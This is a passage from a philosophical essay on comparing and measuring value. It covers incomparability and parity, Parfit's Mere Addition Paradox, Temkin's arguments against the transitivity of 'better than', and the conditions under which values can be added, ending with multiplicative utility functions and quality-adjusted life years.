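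The series of sculptors also resembles the heap of sand in the sorites paradox. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, argues that Chang's argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable". Chang had suggested that the word isn't vague, because comparability doesn't come in degrees as baldness does, but she was not sure that this was decisive.

Chang puts more weight on how we settle unclear cases. If Jack has to classify a borderline bald man as bald or not bald, he may as well toss a coin, and he has no real disagreement with Jill if her coin lands the other way. But if Jack decides that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo and Jill decides that he wasn't, they disagree and can give reasons. It would be stranger still to toss a coin over whether keeping a promise is morally better than making many people happy. A defender of vagueness could answer that Jack and Jill disagree about how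 much each aspect of creativity should count. Chang thinks that this disagreement is just as real, and that any kind of vagueness that allows it would need a new theory. She seems right that a coin toss would be out of place, but people also argue about borderline cases of "cruel" or "fair", and few would conclude that those words aren't vague.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that one thing is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two things are on a par if reason permits us to prefer either. On this view, Raz's young musician may reasonably choose either the law or the clarinet, and a small rise in the lawyer's salary would not make choosing the clarinet a mistake. *On the Possibility of Parity* (2026) proposes representing the value of such things by a list of numbers, one for each respect, without combining them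 into a total.

### Capabilities that cannot replace each other

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks that important human goods have no common scale, so a society cannot make up for a lack of one by providing more of another. She judges societies by their citizens' capabilities, meaning what each person is able to do and to be. *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* (Nussbaum 2003) lists ten central ones, including bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. In her view, a just society must secure all ten for every citizen up to some threshold. A society that neglects one to promote the others has "shortchanged its citizens" and is unjust, even if, for example, it denies women the vote but gives them better hospitals.

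Nussbaum's claim is about justice, and it does not imply that a society without one of the ten has lost most of what makes life there good. She illustrates this with motorcycle helmets. Some riders would pay a lot to be free of a law requiring helmets, while some citizens would pay hardly anything for the right to vote. Nussbaum still thinks that taking away the vote violates basic justice and that the helmet law does not. She calls the loss of a basic entitlement a cost of a distinctive kind, and says that this difference is "independent of the cost" in terms of what people would pay.

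What people would pay may be a bad measure of what they lose. Nussbaum would agree, since she thinks that people who live with injustice often adjust their preferences to it. A woman who would pay nothing for the vote may still lose a great deal without it. But to show that she does, we would need another measure of her loss, and Nussbaum does not supply one. She argues in *Creating Capabilities* (2011) that the central capabilities differ in quality and that putting them on a single numerical scale distorts them. Her theory of justice also deliberately offers no overall assessment of the quality of life in a society.

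A society can also be just even if its members' lives are less good than they could be, because capabilities are opportunities, which people need not use. A person who is fasting may eat as little as a person who is starving, but only the one who is fasting could choose to eat. A society whose members are free to play but almost never do has not wronged them, though their lives may be duller than those of people who play. Nussbaum grants that it would be odd to call a society good because of capabilities that nobody used. So even a society that meets all ten thresholds could lack something valuable.

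### Comparing wholes that lack something

We don't need a common scale to know that a missing good makes things worse. Suppose two futures differ only in that one has friendship and the other does not. If friendship adds something good and does no harm to the rest, the future with friendship is better, whatever weight friendship should have. We need the condition about harm because, as Chang points out, values may be organic unities, and more pleasure could make a life worse by unbalancing it.

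The size of the loss is much harder to determine. If the future without friendship is as good as a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the complete future and a 60 per cent chance of extinction, the share lost is 60 per cent. But the small-improvement argument may apply to such gambles too. Perhaps the gamble is clearly better than the future without friendship at a 90 per cent chance of the complete future and clearly worse at 10 per cent, but at 55 per cent neither is better, even if the chance is raised to 56 per cent. Then no single chance makes the two equally good, and the share lost has no exact value.

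That does not always make it indeterminate whether most of the value is lost. The answer depends on where the unclear chances lie.

| Chances at which neither option is clearly better | Possible shares lost | Is more than half the value lost? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 80% to 95% | Yes |
| 40% to 70% | 30% to 60% | No determinate answer |
| 75% to 90% | 10% to 25% | No |

Someone who claims that a future without friendship has lost most of its worth can therefore accept that friendship has no common measure with other goods. But she has to show that the gamble would be clearly better than that future even at a 50 per cent chance, and she cannot show this just by pointing out that friendship is unlike any other good.

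The ranges suit Broome's view, on which each acceptable way of making "better" precise would give an exact share. They suit Chang's view less well, because she argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value cannot represent things that are on a par. On her view, the middle row would show only which gambles are better or worse than the future, not that the future's value is between 40 and 70 per cent of the complete future's.

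Suppose one future has no friendship, another has no knowledge, and each has every other good in full. Both are worse than the complete future, but each has a good that the other lacks. If neither seems better, and slightly better music in the future without friendship would not make it better than the one without knowledge, the two may be incomparable. In that case, losing friendship is neither worse than losing knowledge, nor less bad, nor equally bad.

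Not every pair of goods is incomparable. A future without friendship is surely worse than one without chess, on any reasonable weighting. Feeling that nothing could replace friendship does not make it incomparable with other goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports James Griffin's example of a person who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla ice cream to one of chocolate but may still feel that the vanilla does not replace the chocolate. People can miss something irreplaceable without doubting which option was better.

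When options are incomparable, a loss that happens in stages can also be hard to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who gives up a musical career for a legal one that is neither better nor worse, and then gives that up for a slightly worse version of the musical career. Each change seems permissible, but she ends up worse off than she began. Broome thinks she is irrational only if she endorses both choices at once, not if she repudiates the earlier one. The same could happen to a society. Suppose it starts with 80 units of friendship and 40 of knowledge, exchanges these for 40 and 79, and later moves to 79 and 39. If the middle situation is incomparable with both of the others, neither change makes things worse than they were just before it. But the society ends with less friendship and less knowledge than it had at the start, and comparing the last situation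 with the first shows this without a common scale.

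## Three populations compared: value that depends on the alternatives

Someone who drifts from one incomparable career to another can still see what she has lost by comparing the last with the first. Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox, from *Reasons and Persons*, is a harder problem. Each of its three comparisons seems clear, but they cannot all be right if "better than" works as people usually assume.

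The paradox concerns three populations. In the version below, any life above 0 is worth living.

| Population | First billion people | Second billion people | Average | Total (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | do not exist | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | 100 | 50 | 75 | 150 |
| B | 80 | 80 | 80 | 160 |

A+ adds a billion good lives to A without making anyone worse off, so it does not seem worse than A. B contains the same people as A+, but the better-off half each lose 20 points and the worse-off half each gain 30. B has higher total and average welfare than A+ and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. Yet A seems better than B, because everybody in A has a much better life than anybody in B.

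These judgements conflict if "better than" is transitive. If A is better than B, and B is better than A+, then A must be better than A+. But A+ did not seem worse than A.

Someone who ranks populations by total well-being will deny that A is better than B. Repeating the steps from A to B then leads to the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who ranks them by average well-being will say that A+ is worse than A. But this ranking also implies that if a billion people live at −100, adding a billion more at −99 is an improvement, which few people would accept.

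One can also weaken the third judgement to the claim that B is not better than A. The conflict then disappears, provided A+ and B are both incomparable with A. But many people think B is worse than A, which the weaker claim leaves out.

### Looking at an outcome by itself

The philosopher Larry Temkin takes seriously the more radical possibility that "better than" is not transitive. *Rethinking the Good* (Temkin 2014) presents some of the main arguments from his 2012 book of the same name.

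He thinks people assume transitivity because they accept what he calls the Internal Aspects View. On this view, how good an outcome is depends only on its internal features. If each outcome has its own score, transitivity follows, because when one number is higher than a second and the second is higher than a third, the first is higher than the third. It also follows that adding a third option cannot change how two outcomes compare.

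Moore's organic unities are consistent with this view. Temkin allows different ideals to interact in complicated ways within an outcome, as long as the outcome's final score depends only on what it contains. A believer in organic unities can therefore give every whole a fixed value.

On the Essentially Comparative View, by contrast, the factors that matter in judging an outcome can depend on which alternative it is compared with. A might be better than B on all the factors relevant to comparing A with B, and B better than C on all the factors relevant to comparing B with C, while different factors are relevant to comparing A with C. We therefore have no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive.

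His main example is the Narrow Person-Affecting View. On this view, we should make the people who will exist whatever we choose as well off as possible, and ignore people whose existence depends on our choice, except to avoid harming them. An outcome harms such a person only if another available outcome would have been better for that person. The view extends Jan Narveson's remark that we favour "making people happy", but are neutral about "making happy people".

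The view reproduces all three judgements about Parfit's populations. If only A and A+ are possible, the original people do equally well in both, and the extra people are not harmed, so neither population is worse. If only A+ and B are possible, all two billion people will exist either way, and B is better because the gains exceed the losses. If only A and B are possible, the original people lose 20 points each in B, and the extra lives do not make up for these losses.

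When all three are available, the extra people in A+ now have a complaint, because they could have had 80 in B instead of 50. No one loses anything in A, the original people lose a total of 20 billion points in B, and the extra people lose 30 billion in A+. If everyone's losses count equally, A is therefore best and A+ worst, although A+ was not worse than A when B was impossible.

Temkin gives a similar example in which ten billion people live at level 1,000 and can settle another planet with ten billion new people.

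| Outcome | Existing people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| No settlement | 1,000 | – |
| Near planet | 1,100 | 800 |
| Distant planet, same new people | 800 | 1,100 |

Settling the near planet is better than staying put, because the existing people gain and the new people have good lives. Staying put is better than settling the distant planet. By transitivity, settling the near planet should be better than settling the distant one. But if people are going to settle one of the two planets, the same twenty billion people will exist either way, and the two settlements seem equally good.

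He admits that the narrow view is implausible in many other cases and relies on it only for a certain range of cases. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, questions the argument more broadly. He suggests that the idea of an essentially comparative concept conflates two notions that need not go together, and he is unconvinced by many of the arguments that equality and utility are essentially comparative.

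### Two years of torture or one more mosquito bite

Temkin also reaches this conclusion through a spectrum argument, which he credits to Stuart Rachels and which does not depend on creating people. It resembles the sequences of pleasures that led from ecstasy to the oyster. There we assumed transitivity and looked for a break between neighbouring pleasures, whereas here transitivity is one of the claims we might give up.

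Most people would rather have a pain for a certain time than a slightly milder pain for two, three or five times as long. Imagine two very long lives. One contains fifteen mosquito bites a month and two years of excruciating torture, which the person later forgets and which does no lasting damage. The other contains sixteen bites a month and no torture. Most people prefer the second life, however long both last. But a series of lives can connect the first to the second, each replacing the previous life's pain with one that is slightly milder and much longer, until only the extra monthly bite remains. Each life in the series seems better than the next. By transitivity, the life with torture should be better than the life with one more bite a month.

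Temkin reports that over 95 per cent of the thousands of people he has asked give the usual answer to each question. At the lecture on which the article draws, only one person in an audience of about forty chose the torture. These were shows of hands, and he does not report how people reacted to a complete chain with specific intensities and times.

Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, doubts that anyone could fill in such a chain within a life we can imagine. If each pain is 10 per cent milder than the last and lasts twice as long, a chain that starts with two years of torture at intensity 100 takes 44 steps to reach an intensity of about 1, and the last pain lasts about 35 trillion years. Our reactions to such a life are poor evidence. He adds that if a person's character and memories changed as ours do, she might not care about the distant stages of her life as her own.

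Temkin has suggested, in a passage that Voorhoeve quotes, that seven fairly small steps might be enough to get from 1 year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites. But seven steps cannot be very small. If the intensity falls evenly from 99 to 1, the last step goes from 64 years at intensity 15 to 128 years at intensity 1. Multiplying intensity by duration gives 960 for the shorter pain and only 128 for the longer one. By this measure, which supports the first few comparisons, the longer pain is much less bad, so the chain fails at the last step.

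Voorhoeve also thinks that the judgements in a well-specified chain would be unreliable. Psychologists have found that when two options are similar in one respect, people tend to give that respect too little weight and concentrate on the other. Neighbouring pains have similar intensities, so people focus on how long they last. When people compare torture with a mosquito bite, they focus on the difference in intensity instead. Temkin asks in reply whether Voorhoeve would accept a pain of −596 for four years to avoid one of −597 for two. Few people would. But a chain with such tiny steps would include pains that last far longer than the universe has existed, so Temkin's best reply to the doubt about attention makes the problem of length worse.

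The philosopher Michael Huemer adds that our feelings do not grow in proportion to large numbers. A billion years of discomfort may be a thousand times as bad as a million, but nobody feels a thousand times as much horror at it. This is a reason to distrust the judgment that no number of bites could be worse than torture. Someone who rejects that judgment keeps transitivity, but must accept that a long enough life would be better with the torture than with the extra bite.

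### Adding across people and days

The view that no number of bites could be as bad as torture is part of a wider objection to simply adding up well-being. Temkin thinks that no number of people each enjoying one lick of a lollipop could justify an innocent person's years of agony followed by a slow and lonely death. Someone who just adds pleasures and pains has to say that enough licks would. Temkin concludes that we care how well-being is distributed and what difference it makes to people's lives, not just how much of it there is.

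In another of his examples, adding up value by day and adding it up by person give opposite results. One person exists on the first day and spends it in Hell. On the second day she moves to Heaven forever, and two new people arrive in Hell. On the third day those two join her in Heaven and six more people arrive in Hell, and so on forever. In a second world, Heaven and Hell are swapped. Day by day, the second world is better, since from the second day on it has twice as many people in Heaven as in Hell. But person by person, the first world is far better, because everyone in it spends one day in Hell and the rest of eternity in Heaven.

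He prefers the first world, and it is hard to disagree. However, the conflict depends on the worlds never ending. If both stopped after the fourth day, 18 of the 27 people in the first world would have known only Hell, so that world would no longer be better for everyone. Voorhoeve thinks cases with infinitely many people are of little use for judging principles of distribution. The example still shows that "count everyone's good equally" does not fully specify how to add, since one must also decide whether to add within days or within lives.

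### Is "better" transitive by definition?

Broome holds that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better than", as it is of "heavier than". If A is heavier than B, and B is heavier than C, we know that A is heavier than C without weighing them against each other. Huemer agrees. He thinks that "better" means "having a higher degree of goodness", and that a thing's degree of goodness doesn't depend on what it is compared with.

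Temkin replies that people may define the phrase as they like, but that they also use it to mean that, from an impartial point of view, there is most reason to rank one outcome above another. Whether that relation is transitive depends on what the reasons are, which a definition cannot settle. I think this is a fair reply to the argument from meaning. But it does not show that the reasons do vary in the way he describes, and he no longer claims to have proved it. He used to say that transitivity fails, but now says that it conflicts with other very plausible claims, and compares himself to a juggler who has to drop one of several precious balls and cannot bear to drop any.

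There is also a practical objection to giving it up. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay £1 for each improvement. Starting with A, she pays to swap it for C, then for B, then for A again, and is left with what she started with, minus £3. Voorhoeve is sympathetic to Temkin's answer that being exploitable in this way does not make a person irrational. She faces a worse difficulty if she must choose one of the three options, since whichever she takes, another is better.

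Huemer has an argument that does not involve money. Suppose there are four pains, A, B, C and D, each worse than the one before it, except that A is also worse than D. B is worse than A and D is worse than C, so having B and D together seems worse than having A and C together. But A is worse than D and C is worse than B, so having A and C together also seems worse than having B and D together, which is a contradiction.

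The argument assumes that replacing every part of a collection with something worse always makes the collection worse. This is a form of independence, which may fail if there are organic unities. Someone who accepts Moore's principle could therefore reject the argument, but would have to explain why two separate pains should interact, and nothing in the example suggests that they do.

### Something good that is worse than something bad

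Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, draws a stranger consequence from spectrum arguments by mixing pleasures with pains. The first life in his sequence contains about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. In each later life, the pleasure is slightly more intense than in the life before but lasts half as long, and the pain is slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life contains three years of ecstasy and about 33 million years of very mild pain.

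Someone who shares Temkin's reactions should say that each life is worse than the one before, since the pleasure gets much shorter and the pain much longer. She should also say that the first life is bad, because no amount of mild pleasure makes up for the agony, and that the last is good. Nebel adds only the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. Since the first life is bad, the second must be bad, and so on to the last, which contradicts the judgment that the last life is good.

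Nebel's argument doesn't assume transitivity, but its principle is close to it. If "bad" means "worse than an empty life", the principle is that anything worse than a life that is worse than an empty life is itself worse than an empty life. A defender of the comparative view could reject this for the same reasons as before, but she would then face a serious problem. Nebel points out that if the matching principle for good things were false, someone could be in a position where she ought to want one outcome and ought to prefer a second to it, yet has no reason to want the second. He doubts that anyone could even want the first and prefer the second to it without wanting the second.

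Suppose we repeatedly add many hairs to a head while spreading them a little less evenly, until there is a bald spot six inches across. Each head may seem hairier than the last, yet the final head is bald. Temkin's answer is that perhaps "hairy" and "hairier" have different criteria. Nebel finds it hard to believe that the number of hairs could matter to being hairier but not to being hairy. He suspects that the spectrum arguments resemble the puzzle about the heap of sand.

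### Describing the options more fully

One can accept that value depends on the alternatives and still keep transitivity. Handfield takes this position in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, and Voorhoeve works it out for choices between groups of people. Suppose we can save one young person from death, ten thousand people from a considerable impairment, or several billion from a very slight one. On the view Voorhoeve considers, a person's claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.

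| Available options | Best choice |
|---|---|
| The one or the ten thousand | The ten thousand |
| The ten thousand or the billions | The billions |
| The one or the billions | The one |
| All three | The ten thousand |

On this view, the ranking is transitive, although the first three rows look circular. Helping the billions while someone is left to die is a different outcome from helping them when nobody's life is at stake, because their claims count only in the second case. Helping the billions when their claims count is better than helping the ten thousand, which is better than saving the one, which is better than helping the billions when their claims do not count.

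The same method works for Parfit's populations. It treats A+ as one outcome when the extra people could have had 80, and as a different outcome when the best they could have had was 50. Only the first is worse than A. The method needs some restriction, because if we could describe each option differently in every comparison, we could remove any conflict, and transitivity would not rule anything out. Voorhoeve therefore distinguishes outcomes only by features that the moral view itself treats as grounds for choice.

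Temkin complains that transitivity then loses its usefulness. Someone choosing among seven cars can test two at a time, discard the worse one, and find the best after six comparisons, but only if a car does not become better or worse when others are added to the choice. Voorhoeve agrees that decisions may become more cumbersome, but thinks that transitivity matters mainly because it ensures that there is always an option no other option beats, which his ranking also ensures.

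He also questions how many people share the underlying judgements. In the only relevant survey he knows of, a minority of respondents accepted both the limited adding and the limited refusal to add that together produce the circle.

### A cap on each ideal

The 2012 book also sketches a model on which ideals such as equality, justice, freedom, well-being and perfection can each add only so much to the value of an outcome. It compares this to gymnastics under the older scoring rules, when no performance in a single event could earn more than 10, so a brilliant vault could not make up for missing the other events. On this model, a vast number of lives barely worth living could earn at most the maximum for well-being, and a smaller population that also did well on other ideals could be better overall. The sketch is tentative, and the book allows that another model might work better.

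If there are five ideals, including freedom, and each can contribute at most 20 points, an outcome that reaches every cap loses 20 per cent of its value without freedom, as it would under a plain sum. But the cap applies only to points, so a single ideal can account for more than 20 per cent of the value of an imperfect outcome.

| Outcome | Value with freedom | Value without freedom | Share lost |
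|---|---|---|---|
| Five ideals at their caps of 20 | 100 | 80 | 20% |
| Freedom at 20, the other four at 5 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Freedom at its cap of 60, the other four at caps of 10 | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| Five ideals at 20, and the absence of freedom counts as −20 | 100 | 60 | 40% |

The last row covers a version of the model in which an ideal can subtract value as well as add it. An outcome can therefore lose most of its value only if the caps are unequal, it has large negative scores, or it was already scoring badly on the other ideals. We cannot tell from the caps alone which of these holds.

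Huemer objects that caps can make an outcome count as worse even when it is better for most people and worse for nobody. Suppose everyone in one huge population has the same low level of well-being, while in another nobody has less than that and most people have much more. Both are close to the cap for well-being, perhaps at 19.8 and 19.9. If equality adds 20 to the equal population and only 5 to the other, their totals are 39.8 and 24.9, so the equal population ranks higher. One could set separate caps for lives at different levels, but then a population spread over five levels might score 50 while one with everyone at the highest level scores 10. A defender can reply that the model does not require separate caps, but this answers only the second objection.

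His third objection is that, if well-being has a cap, the value of having a child depends on how many people lived in ancient Egypt and how happy they were. That is odd, and it affects any view on which extra lives add less value when there are already many, so it counts against ceilings in general and not only against this model.

### Worth compared with what?

Every outcome still has a score under a cap, but some may not have one under the Essentially Comparative View. Nebel states this view as the claim that, for some outcomes, either there is no answer to how good they are by themselves, or the answer has no special relevance to how they compare with others.

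In Parfit's populations, moving from A to A+ loses nothing if those are the only possibilities, but loses 30 billion points if B is also possible, even though the lives in A and A+ are the same in both cases. In the planets example, moving directly from no settlement to the distant planet leaves each existing person 200 points worse off. Going by way of the near planet first makes things better, then makes them neither better nor worse. No single number for the distant settlement fits both routes.

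If a future without friendship or variety would contain entirely different people from the complete one, and all their lives would be worth living, nobody in it is worse off than they could have been. On the narrow view, such a future therefore involves no loss. Temkin concedes that the narrow view is not plausible in cases like this, so anyone who thinks that the future has lost most of its worth must appeal to some other ideal.

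One can still measure the loss with gambles between the complete future and extinction. But if value is essentially comparative, adding another possible future to the options could change the resulting percentage.

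## Wine with dinner and health scores: when value can be added up

A diner prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so he cannot say which wine he likes better until he knows what is for dinner. Suppose beef with red is worth 10 to him, beef with white 6, fish with white 8 and fish with red 4. Scoring the food and the wine separately and adding the scores cannot produce these figures, because red would need a higher score than white to fit the beef dinners and a lower score to fit the fish dinners.

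In Temkin's examples, an outcome may have no single value. Each of these dinners has one, but it is not the sum of a value for the food and a value for the wine. Economists and decision theorists have worked out when a value can be broken down into such a sum.

### What a sum requires

A group of elements is preferentially independent of the rest if the ranking of its possible levels stays the same whatever levels the rest are fixed at. The diner's wines are not preferentially independent of the dish, because changing the dish reverses their ranking. But suppose his ranking of the options for any dinner or group of dinners doesn't depend on what he eats for the rest of the week. For example, he prefers beef with red to fish with white on Monday whatever he eats on the other days. Then the value of his week may be a sum of seven terms, one for each dinner. So whether value adds up can depend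 on what one counts as an element.

Testing the elements one at a time is not enough to show that their values can be added. Suppose the value of a life is its friendship plus the product of its knowledge and its enjoyment, *f* + *ke*, and that all three levels are above zero. More of each good is always better, so each passes the test by itself. But suppose one life has 2 units of friendship and 1 of knowledge, and another has 1 unit of friendship and 3 of knowledge. If enjoyment is 1 in both, their values are 3 and 4, so the second life is better. If enjoyment is 0.25 in both, their values are 2.25 and 1.75, so the first is better. The ranking of combinations of friendship and knowledge depends on enjoyment, so no sum of separate values for the three goods can reproduce it.

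Around 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu proved that excluding such reversals is nearly all that a sum requires. If the level of each element can vary continuously, a sum of one term for each element can represent a ranking of wholes under three conditions:

- At least three elements matter, so that a change in the level of each sometimes makes a whole better or worse.
- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Any two wholes are comparable, and a tiny change in one of them cannot lift it past many others at once.
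- Every group of elements is preferentially independent of the rest.

The condition in the middle already excludes incomparable careers, rankings that run in a circle and strict priority for a higher good.

Five elements form 30 groups that leave something out, but not all of them need to be tested. Terence Gorman, another economist, showed in 1968 that if two overlapping groups are each independent of the rest, then so are the elements they share, all their elements combined, and the elements that belong to only one of them. If each element matters whatever the levels of the others, it is therefore enough to test four overlapping pairs, such as knowledge and friendship, friendship and enjoyment, enjoyment and freedom, and freedom and variety.

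We can construct the terms of the sum by measuring one good against another. Suppose a fixed improvement in knowledge, such as the difference between leaving school and finishing a degree, is exactly as good as going from one hour a week with friends to two, or from two hours to four, or from four to eight. These three steps in friendship are then equal in value, though not in hours. Independence guarantees that they stay equal however much the person enjoys her life. Nebel asked what could give the plus sign a meaning for value, as laying rods end to end does for length. Here trade-offs give it a meaning without requiring us to join two lives or two people together.

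With only two elements, independence applies to each one separately, which is too weak to guarantee that their values can be added up. Suppose a meal is worth *x* + *y* + *xy*², where *x* is the quality of the wine and *y* the quality of the food. Starting with both at 0, raising the wine to 1 is just as good as raising the food to 1, and raising the wine to 2 is just as good as raising the food to 2. If the meal's value were the sum of a value for the wine and a value for the food, then wine at 1 with food at 2 would be just as good as wine at 2 with food at 1. But the formula gives 7 for the first meal and 5 for the second. So for two elements the theorem needs an extra condition, the Thomsen condition, which requires two such meals to be equally good.

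Woodard's formula for well-being, *W* = *E* + *G* + *EG*, satisfies the extra condition. Adding 1 to both sides gives 1 + *W* = (1 + *E*)(1 + *G*), so the logarithm of 1 + *W* is a term for enjoyment plus a term for the goodness of what one enjoys. This sum ranks lives from best to worst in exactly the same order as the formula, even though the amount of well-being that enjoyment contributes depends on what one enjoys, as the formula is meant to capture.

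### One ranking, many possible losses

Suppose the value of a future is *xyz*, the product of its levels of friendship, knowledge and variety. As long as all three levels are above zero, every group is independent of the rest. If one combination of friendship and knowledge beats another, multiplying both by the same level of variety can't reverse the result. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

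log(*xyz*) = log *x* + log *y* + log *z*.

Yet the product is zero when any factor is zero. Independence also fails there, since more friendship improves a future when variety is above 0 but makes no difference when variety is 0. Zero also has no logarithm. Someone could therefore rank all the futures that contain some of each good exactly as a person who adds would, and still think that a future with no variety is worth nothing.

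Even when independence also holds at zero, the ranking does not determine how large the loss is. For example, if each of the five goods has a level from 0 to 1, and one future is better than another if and only if its average level is higher, then the average, its square and its tenth power all rank futures in the same order.

| Score | Complete future | One good missing | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
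| Average level | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| Square of the average | 1 | 0.64 | 36% |
| Tenth power of the average | 1 | 0.11 | 89% |

Judgments about which of two futures is better will never show which row is right. So a person can accept every condition in Debreu's theorem and still believe that a future loses most of its value when one good is missing. A violation of independence doesn't prove a large loss either. The diner's preferences violate independence, but the wrong wine with his fish may be only slightly worse for him.

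### Do organic unities rule out adding?

If two parts are worth 2 and 3 and the whole is worth their product, 6, the whole is an organic unity on Moore's definition. On a logarithmic scale, though, its value is the sum of the values of its parts. Carlson notes that some philosophers object to Moore's definition because it presupposes that values can meaningfully be added, and he thinks it also has more fundamental faults.

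He suggests defining organic unities by a condition he calls monotonicity, which is close to Nebel's independence. Under this condition, *a* is better than *b* if and only if *a* together with *c* is better than *b* together with *c*. Chisholm's example seems to violate it, because adding an identical painting to both the painting and the music reverses their order. No numbers can represent this as addition, because *a* would have to be greater than *b* while *a* + *c* was less than *b* + *c*. Changing the scale does not help here, although it did with the product.

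Carlson has argued that, contrary to the usual opinion, Moore's principle is compatible with additive measurement. He thought superior goods were harder to reconcile with additive measurement. If organic unities are defined as violations of monotonicity, they appear to rule out adding. The two positions are easier to reconcile if "organic unity" covers wholes whose value is the product of their parts' values, since these fit Moore's words and still satisfy monotonicity when the values are positive.

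On the conditional account, music can become more valuable when it accompanies a painting, so the value of the whole might still seem to be the sum of the values its parts have within it. Carlson tests this idea with an example from Sven Danielsson. Either Alf or Beth commits a crime, which is equally bad whoever commits it, and the court punishes Beth. Most people think the outcome is worse if she is innocent, including people who see nothing good in making criminals suffer.

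Suppose that each crime is worth −10 by itself, that Beth's crime with her punishment is worth −11, and that Alf's crime with Beth's punishment is worth −18. If the punishment is worth −4 in both wholes, Beth's crime must be worth −7 and Alf's −14. Her crime would be less bad than his because the court punished her for it, which is hard to believe. Carlson finds it more reasonable that the crimes are equally bad and that the punishment is less bad when it falls on the person who did wrong. The punishment would be worth −1 in the whole with Beth's crime and −8 in the whole with Alf's.

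On the conditional account, the totals are always right. But additive measurement also requires a part to contribute the same amount to both sides of a comparison, just as attaching the same rod to two others adds the same length to each. A punishment worth −1 in one whole and −8 in another does not contribute the same amount to both.

A defender could reply that only things that actually exist have value in a given situation, so nobody has to compare Beth's crime with a crime that Alf never committed. Carlson answers that too few combinations would then remain to determine a scale. Suppose that *a*, *b* and *c* exist, that *b* and *c* form the only combination, and that the order from best to worst is *bc*, *a*, *b*, *c*. The values 3, 2.5, 2 and 1 fit this order, and they make *bc* equal to the sum of its parts. The values 10, 3, 2 and 1 fit it equally well, but they make *bc* worth far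 more than that sum. Carlson therefore doubts that the conditional account makes value any easier to measure than Moore's account does. If he is right, the choice between the two accounts has to rest on something other than measurement, such as Kant's spectator or Dancy's reasons.

### The multiplicative form

Moorhouse and MacAskill define amounts of value using gambles, which can distinguish between scores that rank futures in the same order. If the right score is the average level, a future with one good missing is as good as an 80 per cent chance of the complete future. If it is the tenth power of that average, the same future is only as good as an 11 per cent chance.

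The decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa used gambles to extend the theory of when values can be added. Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* gives a set of conditions, as many as there are elements, under which the value of a whole must be either a sum or a kind of product. Some of the conditions concern trade-offs between two elements at a time, as in Gorman's result. Another requires that a person's ranking of gambles over a single element not depend on the fixed levels of the others. A person can check conditions like these by answering fairly simple questions, and Keeney applied them to a problem with six objectives in the development of Mexico City's airport.

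Let *U* be the value of the whole, from 0 to 1, and let *u*ᵢ be the value of the level of element *i*, also from 0 to 1. Then

1 + *kU* = (1 + *k*·*k*₁·*u*₁)(1 + *k*·*k*₂·*u*₂) … (1 + *k*·*k*ₙ·*u*ₙ).

The number *k*ᵢ is the value of a whole that has element *i* in full and nothing of the others. The number *k* measures how the elements interact. Because the complete whole is worth 1, the *k*ᵢ determine *k* through the rule that 1 + *k* equals the product of all the terms 1 + *k*·*k*ᵢ. If the *k*ᵢ add up to 1, then *k* is 0 and the value of the whole is the sum of the values of its elements. If they add up to less than 1, *k* is positive and the elements are worth more together than separately. If they add up to more than 1, *k* is negative and each element partly substitutes for the others.

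To find the loss from one absent element, set *u*ᵢ to 0 and leave every other element at 1. The factor for element *i* becomes 1, so

1 + *kU* = (1 + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*·*k*ᵢ).

Solving for *U* gives (1 − *k*ᵢ) ÷ (1 + *k*·*k*ᵢ), and subtracting this from 1 gives

share lost = *k*ᵢ(1 + *k*) ÷ (1 + *k*·*k*ᵢ).

The table applies the formula to five equally important elements. Each column starts from a different value for one element alone.

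| Elements present | 0.5 alone | 0.2 alone | 0.1 alone | 0.01 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share lost without one | 4% | 20% | 33% | 65% |

A whole of this kind loses more than half its value when any one element is missing only if each element alone is worth less than about 3.6 per cent of the total. An opponent can question that figure. Someone who thinks that a future with friendship and none of the other four goods would be worth a tenth of the complete future should put the loss from one missing good at a third. A loss of nearly everything requires extreme figures. Even if each element alone were worth only one ten-thousandth of the whole, a future with four of the five would keep about 10 per cent of the complete future's value.

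These thresholds depend on the multiplicative form, which is much more restrictive than Moore's principle. For Moore, each of the 26 combinations of two or more elements could have a value of its own, but here a single number, *k*, governs them all. Torrance, Furlong and colleagues explain in *Multi-Attribute Preference Functions* that whether the right form is additive, multiplicative or multilinear depends on which kind of preference independence holds. The multilinear form is closest to Moore because it allows a separate term for every combination. If knowledge and freedom each add more value when the other is present, while friendship and variety do not, one value of *k* cannot describe both pairs.

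### Putting numbers on health

Health economists have measured these quantities for one kind of whole, a person's state of health. They score each state on a scale where death is 0 and perfect health is 1, then multiply the score by the years someone spends in that state. Ten years at 0.4 count as 4 quality-adjusted life years, a common measure of a treatment's benefit. The calculation adds across time, whatever rule it uses to combine the parts of health.

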